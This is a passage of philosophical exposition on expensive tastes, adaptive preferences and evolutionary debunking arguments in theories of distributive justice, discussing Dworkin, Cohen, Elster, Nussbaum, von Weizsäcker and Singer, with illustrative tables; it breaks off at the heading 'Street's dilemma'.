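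To show why satisfaction is the wrong thing to equalise, Dworkin describes Jack and Jill, who have the same resources, similar health and about the same enjoyment from day to day. Jack thinks any busy life is worthwhile, while Jill, persuaded by Nietzsche, thinks her life has little value. It seems absurd to move money from Jack to Jill so that she will rate her life slightly higher. Dworkin concludes that we should compare only what people can reasonably regret, and nobody can reasonably regret having no more than a fair share. If so, we need to know what a fair share is before we can compare how well people's lives are going, so we can't use that comparison to work out what a fair share is. Cohen replies that the theory of fair shares could itself be that shares are fair when they give people equal opportunities for welfare.

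### Choice and luck

Cohen agrees with Dworkin about Louis, but his reason is that egalitarians don't pay for expensive tastes that people *choose* to develop. In his view, egalitarians mainly object to exploitation and to brute luck, which is luck that doesn't come from a risk the person could have avoided. People can be unlucky in their tastes, just as they can be unlucky in having a physical disability. Some people feel the cold more and need heavy sweaters and a lot of fuel to be as comfortable as everyone else. By Dworkin's definition they have an expensive taste, but it seems harsh to refuse them help with the heating.

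The hobbies people enjoy can be a matter of luck as well. Paul loves photography and Fred loves fishing, and at current prices Fred can afford his hobby while Paul can't. Dworkin sees no unfairness to correct, since Paul can afford to go fishing as easily as Fred can. But Paul hates fishing and couldn't have helped hating it, so Cohen would subsidise his photography.

Under Cohen's test, someone who could have avoided a disadvantage has no claim to compensation. Someone who couldn't have avoided it but could now overcome it can ask for help overcoming it, but for compensation instead only if that is cheaper. Cohen doesn't criticise Louis for wanting a refined palate, but he thinks Louis should pay for it himself because it is his own business.

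Cohen also argues that identification is the wrong test. A typical lover of rare music wishes the tickets were cheaper, not that she could stop loving the music. Dworkin's exception therefore doesn't cover her, even if she never chose the taste. It also doesn't cover people who have never considered whether they would rather be without their cravings.

Arneson (1989), in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, applies the idea of choice to whole lives. The choices open to someone at the start of adulthood form a tree, and each path through it has an expected satisfaction. People have equal opportunity for welfare if everyone's best path offers the same expected satisfaction, everyone's second-best path does too, and so on, after allowing for differences in how well people can choose and stick to their choices. Inequalities that arise later are acceptable if they result from voluntary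 choice or negligence. Someone who enters adulthood stuck with an expensive taste has a worse tree and needs extra resources to make up for it, but Louis may not need them, because he may have started with as good a tree as anyone.

In Boston Review, John Roemer imagines dividing his estate among three children. Bob wants to climb Everest, Karl needs an eighteenth-century violin, and Alicia's ambitions are cheap. Making them equally likely to succeed would mean leaving most of the money to Bob and Karl. But if all three had equal opportunities in their formative years and developed their ambitions as a result, one can hold them responsible for those ambitions and divide the estate equally.

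Arneson points out that "We are responsible for our preferences" can mean several things. If it means that our preferences came entirely from factors within our control, it is always false. If it means that we could change them now, with some effort or sacrifice, it may be true, but it still allows enough compensation that people who took reasonable steps to adapt could be as satisfied as everyone else. It might also mean that we identify with our preferences, but Arneson doubts that this rules out compensation. He imagines two poor tribes that receive the same subsidy. One uses a psychedelic cactus in its ceremonies and the other a cactus drink. If the price of the psychedelic rises sharply, the first tribe can ask for a larger subsidy without being any less committed to its religion.

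All this assumes that people can be responsible for some of their choices. Arneson accepts that if hard determinism is true, so nobody is responsible for their choices, equal opportunity for welfare amounts to equal welfare. Louis would then get his £80. Cohen says that choices can be more or less genuine, and that the more relevant information someone had, the less cause for complaint they have now. That makes borderline cases easier to handle, but it doesn't help if no choice is genuine to any degree.

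### Does the origin of a taste matter at all?

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon thinks that choosing an interest does not in itself weaken a person's claim to help with it. As Cohen reports his argument, the same strong interest might come from a decision or from a series of chance encounters, and this doesn't seem to affect how much help the person can claim. If people can choose to develop an interest, that only shows that they might never have had it, and so that it is of peripheral importance. On this view, we refuse Louis because nobody needs plovers' eggs. Similarly, someone who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god has a weaker claim to help with the monument than he would have to help with food. Sen and Williams make the related point that one can hold that a thing matters only if somebody wants it, without holding that the strength of the desire decides how much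 it matters.

Cohen responds by describing two people who have the same expensive interest and can no longer lose it. One took it up knowing what it would cost, while the other drifted into it or acquired it before an unforeseeable rise in price. Cohen thinks we might help the first out of charity but owe help to the second as a matter of justice. The example is well designed because it varies how the interest was acquired while keeping the interest the same. But it relies entirely on the reader sharing Cohen's reaction, and Scanlon evidently doesn't share it.

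Scanlon's stronger example is a believer whose religion makes him feel guilty. Most believers didn't choose their religion, so the choice test seems to require compensation for the guilt. But the believer thinks he *ought* to feel guilty and doesn't regard it as bad luck. Cohen therefore amends his test to cover only burdens that people didn't choose and would choose to be without. Someone who loves Alban Berg's music can still qualify, because the high cost of hearing it isn't part of what she values in it.

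### Tastes that rest on a judgement

Cohen later changed his mind about Louis in a 2004 essay, *Expensive Taste Rides Again*, which Knight (2009) examines in *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment*. Cohen clarified that people lose their claim to compensation only if they are responsible for the expense of a taste, and not merely for having it. In a version of Knight's example, Steve learns to prefer steak to hamburgers when both cost £2, and steak then rises to £10 for reasons he couldn't have anticipated. Although he chose the taste, he isn't responsible for its expense, so on Cohen's revised view he has a claim to compensation.

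Cohen also distinguished brute tastes, such as his own liking for Diet Coke, from tastes based on a judgement that something is worth liking. He no longer thought that people should pay for a judgement-based taste just because they chose it or could now get rid of it. If Louis believed that appreciating claret would make his life better, he could have avoided the taste only by going against his own values, which Cohen thought was too much to expect of him. Cohen therefore now saw Louis's identification with his taste as a reason to compensate him, whereas Dworkin had seen it as a reason not to.

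Dworkin had already objected that even the original choice test was "equality of welfare under a different name." Louis chose to cultivate his palate, but he didn't choose the earlier desire that made a cultivated palate attractive to him. If people should be compensated for whatever they didn't choose, it seems Louis should be too. In his reply to the 2004 essay, Dworkin distinguished bad luck in having a preference from bad luck in how much it costs to satisfy. Cohen's revised position relies on the second kind. But in Dworkin's theory, what other people want helps determine what a fair share is. If steak is expensive because many people want it, Steve can have a fair share and still be unable to afford much steak.

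Knight doubts that Cohen's revised test would deny compensation to many people. Suppose someone likes Diet Coke. If he set out to like it, he must have seen some value in liking it, so the taste rests on a judgement. If a barman gave him one by mistake and he was hooked from the first sip, he didn't choose the taste. If he tried it out of curiosity, he could have avoided the taste only by going against his judgement that it was worth finding out what the drink was like. Compensating everyone in these positions comes close to making everyone equally satisfied, the policy that Louis's case seemed to refute. Knight suggests instead that a value judgement might be an obstacle to full responsibility, but doesn't assume that it always is.

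### Three people with the same taste

Louis might have two neighbours, Maud and Ned, who also need claret and plovers' eggs to be as satisfied as other people. Louis believes a discerning palate makes for a better life, knew what it would cost and is glad he acquired it. Maud grew up on claret and plovers' eggs, enjoys them without any theory about their merits, and can't learn to like anything else as much. Ned developed a craving for them in his youth through no fault of his own, can't get rid of it and wishes he could.

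| Does each get extra money? | Louis | Maud | Ned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal satisfaction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rawls | No | No | No |
| Dworkin | No | No | Yes |
| Cohen, 1989 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Arneson | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cohen, 2004 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Dworkin disagrees with Arneson and the early Cohen about Maud, whose taste is unchosen but welcome. They would also disagree about Ned if he had cultivated his craving as an adult, after a wise teacher warned him that it would make him miserable. Ned would still have a handicap by Dworkin's test, since he would still wish the craving gone, but by the 1989 choice tests he would be in the same position as Louis. Cohen, who came up with the teacher, suspects that Dworkin would feel less sympathy for Ned after hearing about the warning.

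Dworkin's test therefore works like a present-state rule, although it uses people's attitudes to their tastes as well as the tastes. The choice tests are historical, but they depend on present facts too. If a cheap course of therapy could teach Maud to enjoy hens' eggs, in 1989 Cohen would have offered her the therapy and stopped paying for plovers' eggs.

### Grapefruits and avocados

These arguments often appeal to what seems fair, so it helps to know what other people think. In *On Dividing Justly* (1984), Menahem Yaari and Maya Bar-Hillel asked applicants to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem how to divide 12 grapefruits and 12 avocados between Jones and Smith, who couldn't trade afterwards. In one version, answered by 163 people, Jones and Smith want the fruit only for a vitamin. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams from a grapefruit and nothing from an avocado, while Smith's gets 50 milligrams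 from either. In another version, answered by 122 people, they want it for its taste. Jones would pay up to a dollar a pound for grapefruits and detests avocados, while Smith would pay up to 50 cents a pound for either.

| Division | Needs (vitamin) | Tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Each gets 6 grapefruits and 6 avocados | 8% | 9% |
| Jones gets 6 grapefruits, Smith the rest | 0% | 4% |
| Jones gets 8 grapefruits, Smith the rest | 82% | 28% |
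| Jones gets 9 grapefruits, Smith the rest | 8% | 24% |
| Jones gets 12 grapefruits, Smith the avocados | 2% | 35% |

If Jones gets eight grapefruits, each man gets 800 milligrams of the vitamin. In the taste version, the same division gives the two men shares of equal value, measured by what each would pay for his own. Most respondents were willing to give Smith a third of the grapefruits to make up for his poor absorption, but far fewer were willing to do so because he liked the fruit only mildly. The most popular division in the taste version gives each man 12 pieces of fruit and produces the greatest total value.

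The respondents treated needs and tastes differently, even when the numbers were the same. But Yaari and Bar-Hillel didn't tell them how Jones came to detest avocados or whether Smith could learn to like fruit more. Respondents may have assumed that people can control their tastes, as Rawls does, or they may have thought health more important than enjoyment, as Scanlon would. They may also have doubted that willingness to pay measures satisfaction. A test of the choice view would have to keep the preferences the same and vary their history, for instance by telling some respondents that Smith grew up with his tastes and others that he trained himself to have them.

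Later experiments came closer to testing responsibility. In *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (2007), Alexander Cappelen and colleagues had students choose how much money to invest, while chance decided whether their investments doubled or quadrupled. The students were then paired and proposed how to divide their joint earnings. The paper estimated that about 44% of them considered an equal split fair. Another 38% favoured shares in proportion to what each person had invested, which holds people responsible for their choices but not for their luck, and 18% thought people should keep what they had earned. In *Just Luck* (2013), Cappelen and other colleagues let people choose between safe and risky payments. Many participants distinguished between inequalities that came from luck and those that came from choices. But a majority also favoured some redistribution once the results were known,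 although everyone had faced the same options. Both experiments were about responsibility for investments and bets, so they don't show what people think about responsibility for tastes.

### From shares of money to weights

Even if Louis should pay for his own taste, it doesn't follow that his preferences should count for less in a collective decision. Those who think he should pay would refuse him another £20, but nobody in this debate wants to take away his £60 or stop him spending it on claret. The closest equivalent in a vote would be to refuse him extra weight, leaving him with the same weight as everyone else.

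The case of Jude, which Cohen takes from Dworkin, is another argument against penalizing people for cultivating expensive tastes. Jude used to need very little money to be as satisfied as other people. Then he read Hemingway and cultivated a love of bullfights, so he now needs more than before, but still less than anyone else. Equal opportunity for welfare would keep him poor, because he could have avoided the new taste. Cohen sees no injustice in giving him the money to travel to Spain.

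Besides, most of the aggregation rules discussed so far would not give Louis a larger share because of his expensive taste, though rules that try to make people equally satisfied would. Before he acquired the taste, a pound did as much for him as for Iris, so a rule that adds up satisfaction on a common scale would have been indifferent between all ways of splitting the £120. Now that a pound does half as much for him, the same rule gives Iris everything. The Nash solution, which needs no common scale, gives them £60 each before and after, and range normalisation also cancels the change. Under a simple sum of satisfactions, Maud and Ned would lose out along with Louis, so the choice tests would be a reason to give the two of them more weight, not to give Louis less.

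A town choosing a building also differs from Louis buying his dinner, because everyone gets the same building. If a library and a stadium cost the same, someone who taught himself to love libraries asks no more of his neighbours than someone who grew up with them. To show that he asks too much, one would have to add that influence over joint decisions is itself a resource, that each person has a fair share of it, and that cultivating a preference can take someone over that share. This is plausible for Dora, who changed her tastes to shift the result, but much less plausible for someone who simply came to enjoy reading.

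The debate about expensive tastes applies more directly when one option costs more than another, but it mainly supports charging people differently. If the town builds an opera house for people who chose to love opera, they can pay more of the cost through tickets. Paul never chose to prefer photography to fishing, so in Cohen's view the town should help him, as subsidised leisure centres already help people like him.

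## Preferences adapted to limited options

The debate about Louis concerns people who want more than others can easily give them. But some people, whom Rawls mentioned only in passing, want little because they have never been able to get much. A present-state rule gives them little because it goes by what they want now.

Elster (1982), in *Sour grapes*, turned this into a general objection to utilitarianism. He asked why the satisfaction of wants should decide what a society does if the available options have already shaped those wants. His example is the fox in the fable, who can't reach some grapes and concludes that they are sour. The fox stops wanting the grapes because he thinks he will never get them, so a utilitarian sees no loss in keeping him away from them. Elster calls a preference adaptive when it has adjusted to the options a person has or expects to have.

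His argument has roughly these premises:

1. Under a present-state rule, the case for an outcome rests on how well it satisfies the preferences people have now.
2. People's preferences sometimes adjust, without anyone intending it, to what those people think they can get.
3. When this happens, people don't want something because they can't have it.
4. If a restriction has caused people not to want something, their not wanting it can't help to justify the restriction.
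5. Present preferences don't always reveal whether they have adjusted in this way.

Elster concludes that "ethics needs history". He never states the fourth premise in these words, but the example of the fox is an objection to utilitarianism only if something like that premise is true.

### Learning, self-discipline and adaptation

Elster objects to only some of the preferences that suit a person's circumstances. A farm labourer who would rather not move to the city might move anyway and, after a year, prefer it. He may have learned what city life is like, or he may just have got used to it. Elster's test is whether the change reverses when the labourer goes back to the farm. If he still prefers the city, he has probably learned something, and his new preference should count for more than the old one because he now knows both ways of life. If he goes back to preferring the farm, his preference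 just changes with where he lives, and it gives no reason to put him in either place. Elster admits that the test is imperfect, since an addiction can also be irreversible but isn't knowledge.

Adaptation also differs from what Elster calls character planning, which is deliberately training oneself to want what one can get, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend. The planner acts on a desire about his own desires, whereas adaptation happens without the person's awareness and relieves the discomfort of wanting what he can't have. A planner tends to learn to value what he has, while someone whose preferences adapt tends to belittle what he lacks and often ends up wanting less than he could get. In a disappointing marriage, for example, a planner can learn to appreciate his wife's good points, while a man whose preferences adapt may dwell on the faults of the women who turned him down.

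Since we can't usually observe how a preference formed, Elster tentatively suggests looking for reversals in how someone ranks their options. He imagines a man who, while free, ranks being free above being a prisoner in a concentration camp, and being a prisoner above being a guard. Once inside the camp, the man ranks being a guard first, being free second and being a prisoner last. A Stoic might have stopped caring whether he was free or a prisoner, but he would still have ranked both above being a guard. Elster therefore accepts that character planning can create or remove indifference, but treats a complete reversal as a sign that someone's preferences have adapted.

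This test needs a ranking from before the person's options changed, so it can't detect adaptation in someone who was born in the camp. Elster also offers a test that needs no earlier ranking. If a woman wants to do something and knows that she is free not to do it, necessity can't be the reason she wants it. And someone who wants many things she can't have probably doesn't generally tailor her wants to her options. A rule could use both kinds of evidence without tracing anyone's past, though it would need information about people's options as well as their preferences.

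### Was the Industrial Revolution a good thing?

Elster's main example is the Industrial Revolution in Britain. Suppose that villagers wanted little and mostly had it, while their grandchildren in the factory towns had more but wanted much more. Here are some invented totals of satisfaction on a common scale:

| Whose preferences? | Village life | Factory life | A richer factory life |
|---|---|---|---|
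| Villagers | 10 | 6 | 7 |
| Factory workers | 3 | 8 | 12 |

The villagers and the factory workers each prefer their own way of life to the other's. The workers would like a richer version of theirs even more, but nobody can provide it yet. A utilitarian who uses only rankings can't choose between the villages and the towns, while one who adds up satisfaction has to prefer the villages, by 10 to 8. Elster finds this unacceptable. He thinks the workers are frustrated because they have stopped fitting their wants to their circumstances, and that a loss of welfare, however small, shouldn't always outweigh a gain in autonomy, however large. He objects to solving social problems with tranquillisers, and he sees adaptation as a way people tranquillise themselves.

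However, the workers' frustration may have come from false expectations. Elster cites a study of American soldiers in the Second World War, which found more frustration about promotion in the branches where promotion was more common. Better prospects might have made the soldiers want promotion more, but might also have led them to overestimate their chances. A utilitarian can set aside disappointment that comes from false expectations. If most of the workers' frustration was of this kind, the example is no longer a clear choice between welfare and autonomy. Elster thinks that even realistic hopes could have made people unhappy enough to support his argument, but he admits that it has a gap here.

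### Deprived people who don't complain

Elster's villagers are content with a tolerable life, but Amartya Sen had a similar worry about people in severe poverty. He illustrated it with a 1944 survey of an area near Calcutta, conducted the year after the Bengal famine and published in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (Lal and Seal, 1949). Sen reports that 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in "indifferent" health, compared with 2.5% of widows. For indifferent health alone, the figures were 45.6% and zero. Indian widows were generally worse fed and worse treated than widowers, so Sen took the answers to mean that the widows had quietly accepted their deprivation.

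The 1944 survey asked widows and widowers about their health, not about what they wanted. Elster distinguishes adaptive preferences from wishful thinking, which changes how people perceive their situation rather than what they value. A widow who called her health good may have been thinking wishfully, using a low standard for "good", or reluctant to complain to a stranger. The widows could also have been healthier than the widowers, although that seems unlikely. In the Longitudinal Ageing Study in India of 2017–18, widows aged 45 and over were more likely than widowers to have several illnesses at once. The 1944 survey is therefore a good reason to distrust people's own reports of how well they are doing, but weaker evidence that the widows' preferences had adapted.

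Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, describes cases that more clearly involve desires. Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her, because she thought of abuse as painful but part of a woman's lot. Jayamma carried bricks without protest at a kiln where women earned less than men and could not be promoted. Women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh did not think of themselves as malnourished until a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation, after which they became much less content. By Elster's standards, the women in Andhra Pradesh may simply have learned something, in which case Harsanyi's appeal to informed preferences would already cover their case.

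Jayamma's case is harder. The fox used to want the grapes, but someone who has always expected to earn less than men may never have wanted more. A rule then has no earlier preference to restore, unlike in the case of Cal and the stadium. It could use the preferences she would have had if she had grown up with the same prospects as her brothers, but that person would have had a very different life. Nussbaum instead proposes a list of central capabilities, which are things everyone should be able to do and be, such as living in good health and being safe from violence. A just society would secure these for Jayamma whether or not she asked for them. Sen and Williams likewise think that something can be valuable even if nobody desires it, since people under an oppressive regime may lack the courage to desire freedom.

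### Is adaptation what makes these preferences bad?

Critics of Elster can accept that preferences adapt and still reject his fourth premise. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (Bruckner, 2009) argues that many preferences philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* (Pettigrew, 2024) describes a plausible example of such a preference. A teenager who longs to be a great composer discovers that she has little talent for music and a lot for philosophy, and so comes to prefer philosophy. It would be odd for her college to discount her preference when deciding which courses to offer.

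Bruckner distinguishes good adaptive preferences from bad ones by how the person appraises them. This fits the teenager, who can look back on the change and be glad of it. But people's appraisals can adapt too. Pettigrew considers a gay man whose religious community abhors homosexuality. The man comes to prefer relationships with women, then to prefer being someone with that preference, and so on. He may approve completely of his own desires only because the pressure on him was so thorough.

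The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that if the standard examples of adaptive preferences are troubling, it can't be because they are adaptive. Pettigrew mentions a woman in a very patriarchal society who goes hungry so that her husband and children can eat more than they need, and who defends this as a sacrifice worth making. Her preference would harm her health just as much if a blow to the head had caused it. If this harm is why her preference troubles us, a rule for combining values could exclude it because of its content, as Harsanyi excludes sadistic preferences, regardless of how she acquired it.

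Serene Khader, who discusses such women in her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), also starts from a preference's effect on the person who has it. Khader is suspicious of a preference that is incompatible with a person's basic flourishing, that she formed in conditions bad for her flourishing, and that she probably wouldn't have formed in better conditions. This would cover the woman's preference for going hungry, but not her taste in music, even if she likes only the songs she has had a chance to hear. Khader's test requires a view about what flourishing is, which anyone who accepts Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy will resist.

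The content of a preference can't fully explain our worry either. Pettigrew borrows Virginia Woolf's example of a woman so unselfish that she took the leg if there was chicken and sat in the draught if there was one. If a man in a fairly equal society became like this after careful reflection, we might find him strange but almost admirable. We worry about Woolf's character because of how she became so unselfish. Her history therefore seems to matter, but the important part may be something other than adaptation.

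The philosopher David Enoch thinks it is injustice. On his view, people's preferences are not autonomous if they were shaped, in the relevant way, by conditions that violated their rights. This applies to Woolf's character but not to the teenager, since nobody wronged her by giving her more talent for philosophy. But Pettigrew thinks this view applies to too many cases. He imagines a gay man who likes to solve his own problems and joins an activist group only because he can't defeat homophobia alone. Over the years, he comes to value collective action for its own sake. Oppression produced this preference by taking away the alternative, yet nothing seems wrong with it.

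Pettigrew also worries that Enoch's criterion is circular. A society might teach women to be moderately altruistic and men to be moderately self-centred, then give everyone a role that suits them. Whether this society is oppressive seems to depend partly on whether the women's satisfaction is genuine, but on Enoch's account, whether their satisfaction is genuine depends on whether the society is oppressive. Someone with an independent list of rights, like Nussbaum's capabilities, can avoid this circularity by checking whether women lack schooling or the freedom to leave, without first deciding whether their satisfaction is genuine. But their judgment then rests mostly on the list, and a government could secure the rights on it without investigating anyone's preferences.

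Barry (2008), in *Rationality and Want-Satisfaction*, argues that satisfying wants is generally good. He compares Elster's objection with one from Rawls, who thinks that anyone who values the satisfaction of wants will have to cultivate wants that are easy to satisfy. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* recounts Rawls's fear that this would turn us into "bare persons", ready to abandon any loyalty for another that promised more satisfaction. Barry points out that both objections are about wants adapting to what is available. Elster complains that this tends to happen by itself, while Rawls complains that utilitarians would have to do it deliberately and more effectively.

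One can answer Rawls by distinguishing between satisfying the wants people already have and creating new wants in order to satisfy them. Similarly, keeping promises is good, but that is no reason to make as many promises as possible. This distinction doesn't answer Elster, because his example doesn't involve giving the fox a new want. The fox already doesn't want the grapes, and the question is whether that makes it all right to keep them from him.

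### Discounting the preferences of people who are badly off

Pettigrew asks whether a group should leave out its members' adaptive preferences when it combines everyone's preferences, but doesn't answer. Leaving out these preferences could be perverse when people have learned to ask for too little. Suppose a village can afford either a clinic or a road. Sixty villagers prefer the road by 1 unit each on a common scale, and forty widows prefer the clinic by 2 units each. The widows would prefer it by 5 if they had ever had decent medical care, but they have learned not to expect much from doctors. If the village adds up everyone's preferences, the clinic wins by 80 to 60, but if it leaves out the widows' preferences as adaptive, the road wins.

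| Treatment of the widows' preferences | Clinic | Road | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as they are | 80 | 60 | Clinic |
| Halve their weight | 40 | 60 | Road |
| Exclude them | 0 | 60 | Road |
| Use what they would have wanted | 200 | 60 | Clinic |

Discounting the widows' preferences deprives them of a clinic they would have got despite their modesty. If they had come to oppose the clinic, excluding them would make the village more likely to build one, but over their objections. Using their counterfactual preferences is better in this example, but someone other than the widows will probably have to decide what those preferences are.

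Many disabled people deny that their disability makes their lives worse. In *Disability, rationality, and justice*, Begon sees a serious danger in attributing this to adaptation, because doing so adds to the mistrust of a group that already has little influence. But people do get used to mistreatment, and taking their contentment at face value could leave injustices in place. Begon therefore separates preferences that are a poor guide to someone's interests from preferences that are a poor guide to just policy. For example, a wheelchair user who doesn't want to be able to walk may be right about her own interests. If she also never asks for ramps because she has never seen any, her town may still need to build them.

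*Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences* (2020) rejects replacing people's adaptive attitudes, even those produced by oppression, with the attitudes they would have under ideal conditions. Another approach is to judge people's options rather than their preferences. In *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, Terlazzo (2016) proposes an account of autonomy that sets standards for what a person is able to choose, but not for what she chooses. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) proposes a similar idea for a world in which AI systems influence what people want. Its criteria are whether people have meaningful options, understand the consequences, and can refuse, leave or change their aims.

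In the village, this would mean giving the widows access to a doctor for a few years and then asking them again. Elster considers a general policy of letting people try alternatives before committing themselves, but he worries that someone who grew up alternating between town and country would know a lot and have little character. Trying alternatives also takes time and money, and the village may have to choose before anyone learns what the widows would come to want.

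### Can welfare economics survive changing preferences?

The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker also writes about adaptive preferences, but he means something broader and doesn't consider them a defect. He worries that economists use people's preferences to measure how well an economy is doing, when the economy itself affects those preferences. He compares this to measuring a table with a ruler whose length depends on the table. *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare*, published in *Politics, Philosophy & Economics* in January 2026, addresses the same difficulty for large interventions such as environmental policies.

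In *Democracy, the Market, and Human Behaviour*, von Weizsäcker (2012) calls preferences adaptive if they shift towards whatever a person currently has. More exactly, if someone prefers a new basket of goods to the one she is used to, she must still prefer the new one after getting used to it. In his example, half the students in a class receive a coffee mug, and on average the owners ask considerably more for their mugs than the others will pay. His condition is much weaker than Elster's, since the mug owners weren't short of options and needn't have belittled anything.

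Suppose Nora has 9 boxes of tea and 1 of coffee. She values what she has at 9, the product of the two numbers. She values an offer the same way, but subtracts twice the square of the number of boxes she would have to give up. In this table, she has time to get used to each new basket before the next offer.

| Nora has | Value | She is offered | Value of the offer | Does she accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
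| 9 tea, 1 coffee | 9 | 6 tea, 4 coffee | 24 − 18 = 6 | No |
| 9 tea, 1 coffee | 9 | 8 tea, 2 coffee | 16 − 2 = 14 | Yes |
| 8 tea, 2 coffee | 16 | 7 tea, 3 coffee | 21 − 2 = 19 | Yes |
| 7 tea, 3 coffee | 21 | 6 tea, 4 coffee | 24 − 2 = 22 | Yes |
| 6 tea, 4 coffee | 24 | 9 tea, 1 coffee | 9 − 18 = −9 | No |

At the start, Nora prefers 9 and 1 to 6 and 4, but by the end her preference has reversed. We can't tell which basket is better for her from these two rankings alone, just as the utilitarian can't choose between villages and factory towns by rankings alone. But Nora can get from the first basket to the second through a series of swaps that she welcomes, and she can't get back the same way. She welcomes a swap only if it increases the product of tea and coffee, and that product is lower in the first basket. In this sense the second basket is better for her.

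Otto has the opposite habit of always wanting more of whatever he has less of. His story scales up a sequence from Elster, who based it on an earlier paper by von Weizsäcker. Otto begins with 4 boxes of tea and 12 of coffee. He is short of tea, so he gladly exchanges them for 6 of tea and 4 of coffee. Now he is short of coffee, so he accepts 2 and 6, then 3 and 2, then 1 and 3. Each exchange gives him more of what he lacked, but he has gone from 16 boxes to 4. If someone now gives him 3 boxes of tea and 9 of coffee, that is also an improvement, and he is back where he started.

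According to von Weizsäcker's theorem, the difference between Nora and Otto holds generally. Sequences of improvements can never run in a circle if preferences are adaptive, but they sometimes can if preferences aren't adaptive. When there are no circles, we can give every basket a number, like Nora's product, so that one basket's number is higher than another's exactly when a sequence of improvements leads from the second basket to the first. *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker 2013) proves this for preferences that meet conditions of continuity, non-satiation (people always want more) and regularity. An earlier version, *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker 2005), defined adaptive preferences as those that rule out circles and derived the numbers from that definition. Von Weizsäcker warned that his proof doesn't carry over to goods that come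 only in whole units.

The theorem lets us say that some contented people could be better off, without our having to investigate how they became content. Jayamma may not want to be a supervisor, but she might welcome a small pay rise, then some training, then a more skilled job, and by the end she might not want to go back. If so, her present job ranks below the supervisor's, whatever made her satisfied with it. A utilitarian could also compare the villages with the factory towns this way, provided that a series of welcome changes connects them.

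But the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone will take these steps. Nora keeps her 9 boxes of tea if the shop offers her only 6 and 4, and a present-state rule would let her. Von Weizsäcker thinks whole countries get stuck this way. The British, Germans and Swiss all complain about how they pay for health care, but he expects large majorities in each country to vote against adopting either of the other two systems. Gradual improvements might lead from one system to another, but the early steps could cost more than voters are willing to spend.

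The theorem also doesn't guard against changes that people welcome but shouldn't. A man who enjoys each drink a little more than the last may become an alcoholic through a sequence of steps that each count as an improvement. Von Weizsäcker calls such a sequence progress because he takes it as an axiom that people prefer improvement to standing still, even if they know their preferences will change as a result. Elster wouldn't accept that as sufficient, since he also wants to know whether people's new wants are autonomous.

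Finally, the numbers rank baskets for one person and do not determine how much Nora should count compared with Otto. In the 2005 paper, von Weizsäcker sketches an extension to a whole society, but his measure of welfare depends on which initial distribution of goods is the reference point. Someone has to choose that distribution, just as someone has to choose the weights in Harsanyi's sum.

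## Values that come from evolution and upbringing

Jayamma learned to expect little because of how employers treated women, but people who have never been deprived also have values they didn't choose. Most parents care more about their own children than about strangers' children, probably in large part because of natural selection. Ana may want a park partly because humans evolved outdoors and partly because her father took her to one every Sunday.

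A rule that discounted every preference shaped by evolution or upbringing would have almost nothing left to combine. Anyone who wants to discount only some of these preferences therefore has to explain what is wrong with their causes. People usually try to do this with a debunking argument, which is the claim that a value loses support if its cause had nothing to do with whether the value is correct.

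### Explaining a belief away

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the general form:

1. A certain process explains why someone holds a belief.
2. That process does not track the truth.
3. So the belief is unjustified.

Suppose a woman tosses a coin to decide whether to believe that a bridge is safe. Once she remembers the coin, she has no reason to think the bridge is safe. But the way she formed her belief doesn't show that it is false, or support the opposite belief, which someone else may have formed by tossing another coin.

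The first premise is more demanding than it looks, because an irrelevant cause undermines a belief only if it leaves no room for relevant ones. Kahane mentions a speculation that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Even if the disease started Marx thinking about alienation, he might then have found good reasons for his view. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that is no reason to doubt relativity.

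Debunking arguments appeal to moral philosophers because people who disagree about basic values tend to run out of reasons to give each other. Two people who disagree about whether achievement is good in itself may each have only an intuition to offer. If one can show that the other's intuition has a disreputable source, the discussion seems able to continue.

### Singer and the footbridge

In *Ethics and Intuitions*, Singer (2005) bases an argument of this kind on experiments by the psychologist Joshua Greene. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people say you should divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. But if the only way to stop it is to push a very large stranger off a footbridge into its path, most people say you shouldn't.

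Philosophers have looked for a principle that justifies treating the two cases differently. One candidate is that pushing the stranger is wrong because it uses him as a means to save the others. But if the side track looped back towards the five, and the large stranger were lying on it so that his body would stop the trolley, diverting the trolley would also use him as a means. Most people think it would be right to divert it in that case.

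Greene looked for the cause of people's judgments rather than a justification for them. His team scanned people's brains while they considered dilemmas of this sort, and found more activity in areas associated with emotion when the harm was "personal", like pushing someone. The minority who approved of personal harm took longer to answer than those who disapproved. Greene had predicted this because he thought they would first have to overcome an emotional reaction. He also suggests that moral theories that judge acts by their results, and the theories that oppose them, express two psychological patterns that people have had for thousands of years.

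Singer adds an evolutionary explanation. Our ancestors could kill each other only at close quarters, by hitting or strangling, so humans evolved a strong reaction against killing in those ways. Nobody threw a railway switch until about two centuries ago, which is too recent to have affected our inherited emotions. Singer doesn't think it matters morally whether a way of killing was available a million years ago, so he thinks we should save the five in both cases.

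Some of the evidence for this is weaker than it seemed. McGuire and colleagues reanalysed Greene's response times in 2009 and found that the difference came largely from a few dilemmas in which almost everyone quickly rejected the harmful act. The evolutionary explanation is also a guess. Kahane thinks such explanations are far from established, although he adds that the debunker only needs some explanation of this kind to be probably true, not any particular one.

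### Street's dilemma

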